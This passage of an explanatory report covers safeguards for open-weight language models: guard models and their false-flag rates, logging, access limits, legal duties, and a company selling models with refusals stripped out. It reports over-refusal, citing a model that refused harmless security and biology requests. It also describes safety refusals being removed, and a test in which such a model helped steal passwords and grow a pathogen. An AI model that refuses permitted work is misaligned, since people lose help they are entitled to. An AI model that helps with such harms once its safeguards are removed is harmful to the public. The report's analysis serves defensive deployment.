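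The main open guard models differ in how much the deployer can adjust. Meta's Llama Guard labels text safe or unsafe and classifies it using a fixed list of hazards. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", which a strict deployer can treat as unsafe and a permissive one as safe. One version of Qwen3Guard checks an answer token by token, so the software can stop a harmful answer before the model finishes it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy written by the deployer, which makes it the most flexible, but it needs more computing power.

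#### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate guard will mostly flag harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The guard catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its flags are right. The other 50 harmful requests get through.

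In general, the share of flags that are right is

*rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

where *b* is the share of requests that are harmful, *r* is the share of harmful requests that the guard catches, and *f* is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. The table keeps *r* at 95% and changes the other two.

| Harmful requests | Harmless requests wrongly flagged | Flags per million requests | Flags that are right |
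|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,949 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10,940 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 40,910 | 2% |
| 5% | 1% | 57,000 | 83% |

The third row is realistic for some guards. In 2024 Meta reported that Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 4% of the safe answers in the company's own English test. The rate on a real service could be higher or lower, because its users and subjects will differ from the test's. A deployer should measure the rate on a sample of its own traffic before turning on automatic blocking.

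Reviewing all 10,940 flags at one minute each would take about 182 hours. A slower second guard can reduce this work. If it kept 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones, about 1,350 would remain, of which 63% would be correct, but it would also discard 95 harmful requests that the first guard had caught. This calculation assumes that the two guards make unrelated mistakes. Both may wrongly flag a harmless question about poison, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

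Deployers should match the response to the strength of the evidence. One flag may justify withholding an answer or asking the user to rephrase, but it is poor grounds for closing an account. Several flags from one user are usually stronger evidence. At a false-flag rate of 1%, only about one in 1,000 users who send 20 harmless requests would get three or more flags by chance. Repeated flags are weaker evidence when users often ask about the same subject for work, such as nurses who ask about overdoses. A person should look at the conversation before the deployer bans anyone.

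#### Logs and access limits

Logs let a deployer investigate abuse and find out what its guard misses, but they can also undo the privacy that made an open-weight model attractive. A hospital could keep the guard's verdict on every request but the full text of only the flagged ones, delete that text after a fixed period and limit who can read it. It would then also need occasional random samples of unflagged conversations to find harmful requests that the guard missed.

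Access limits take effect before anyone reads a log. A deployer can verify customers, give each project its own key and limit how often one account can retry a refused request. Agents also need limits on their tools, such as a list of machines that a security agent may contact.

### A company that sells a model without refusals

Abliteration is a startup that sells access to open-weight models after removing most of their refusals. In August 2026 it launched a version of Zhipu's GLM-5.3. The company says the model does offensive security work and agent testing that other models refuse (Wright, 2026, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*). A spokesperson said the model still won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm.

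The company is addressing a real problem. Wright notes that many customers complained that Anthropic's Fable 5 refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology. A security team that cannot get attack code from its usual model may reasonably pay for one that will write it. Removing refusals also doesn't have to make the model much less capable. Anthropic reported no significant loss of ability when it made its own altered copy of GLM-5.3.

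Abliteration sells controls along with its uncensored model. Customers can write policies that allow, refuse, rewrite or redact a request, or escalate it for review. In the examples on its website, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, software removes a patient's details before they reach the model, and a rule blocks help with harassing a colleague. The service can also send the reason for each decision to the customer's own logging system.

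This closely resembles Nous Research's idea of putting guardrails in the application and has the same weakness, because the customer writes the policy. Abliteration also advertises that it keeps no prompts or answers by default. That protects a defence contractor's secrets, but it removes much of the record Abliteration would need to discover that a customer was a criminal.

Critics doubt that only defenders will buy the service. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, called the launch a "nightmare scenario" and predicted a grey market in models without safeguards. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected that US companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* (Wright, 2026) cites a TechCrunch test in which the company's AI agreed to two requests that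 were not limited to a customer's own lab, writing code to steal Chrome passwords and helping to grow a dangerous pathogen.

The same article covers the launch of a cheaper model, based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 23 October. Earlier that week, researchers had disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about seven in ten websites. Abliteration described the new model as an affordable option for defenders. Defenders did need help that week, but the model could also help attackers target sites whose owners had not yet installed the fix.

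Abliteration could answer some of this criticism by verifying customers before giving them access to its most dangerous capabilities. It could still let those customers generate attack code without refusals, while keeping enough records to investigate abuse. It cannot stop people from altering GLM-5.3 themselves, but they would need expensive hardware and some skill to run such a large model, and customers of a hosted service need neither.

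### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. Article 53 lists four main duties:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must also allow others to use, modify and distribute the model. A custom licence such as Kimi K3's qualifies only if it grants those permissions.

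The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them against attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering. The article does not list requests that a model must refuse.

Someone who alters a model can also take on a developer's legal duties. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, this generally happens when the alteration uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Nous Research used far less than that to train Hermes 3. Most companies that change only a model's refusals will therefore not become its legal developer, even though that change may affect safety more than a much larger training run would.

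US federal law has fewer requirements. Wright reports that the government introduced a voluntary safety check for new models in August 2026 and exempted open-source ones. No federal policy requires a developer to build in particular safeguards. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish a report with each new release. The largest developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The Act's definition of deployment includes letting others modify or copy a model, so the law covers open weights.

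China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop a model without offering such a service, so a company that only uploads weights has fewer duties under these rules than one that runs a chatbot. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), China proposed export controls in October that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that help find software flaws. These controls could add duties for companies that release weights if the final rules treat a public download as an export.

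### How permissive three deployers should be

A public chatbot, a company security team and a research group could all use the same weights but need very different safeguards. The table lists a suggested starting point for each.

| | Public chatbot | Security team | Research group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Anonymous, possibly children | Known employees | Named researchers |
| Trained refusals | Strong for serious harm | Few for security work | Whatever the experiment needs |
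| Guard model | Checks requests and answers | Enforces the agreed scope | Often off during tests |
| Logs | Verdicts and flagged text | All commands and tool use | Full experimental record |
| Access limits | Rate limits and age-appropriate settings | Approved machines only | Isolated computers, no public access |

The public chatbot should be the strictest of the three, because its deployer cannot check who is asking or why. It should still write dark fiction and answer political questions. The deployer should choose a model that does well at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones that look similar, then add a guard for the few subjects where one answer could cause serious injury. Anyone who raises the guard's sensitivity should also count the extra harmless requests it blocks.

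A security team can be much more permissive about attack code, since the employer knows its staff and owns the machines. The team has no similar reason to allow instructions for growing a pathogen, so training a general model to refuse nothing would remove more refusals than the team needs. A narrower fine-tune, combined with network rules that stop an agent from reaching outside machines, fits the work better.

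Researchers who study refusals may need a copy of the model that doesn't refuse, and a filter that blocks dangerous answers would spoil their results. The laboratory therefore has to provide the protection by using isolated computers, limiting access to a few people, and having a second person approve the riskiest experiments. It can usually publish its overall results and its methods for measuring risk while keeping the altered weights and the most dangerous answers private.
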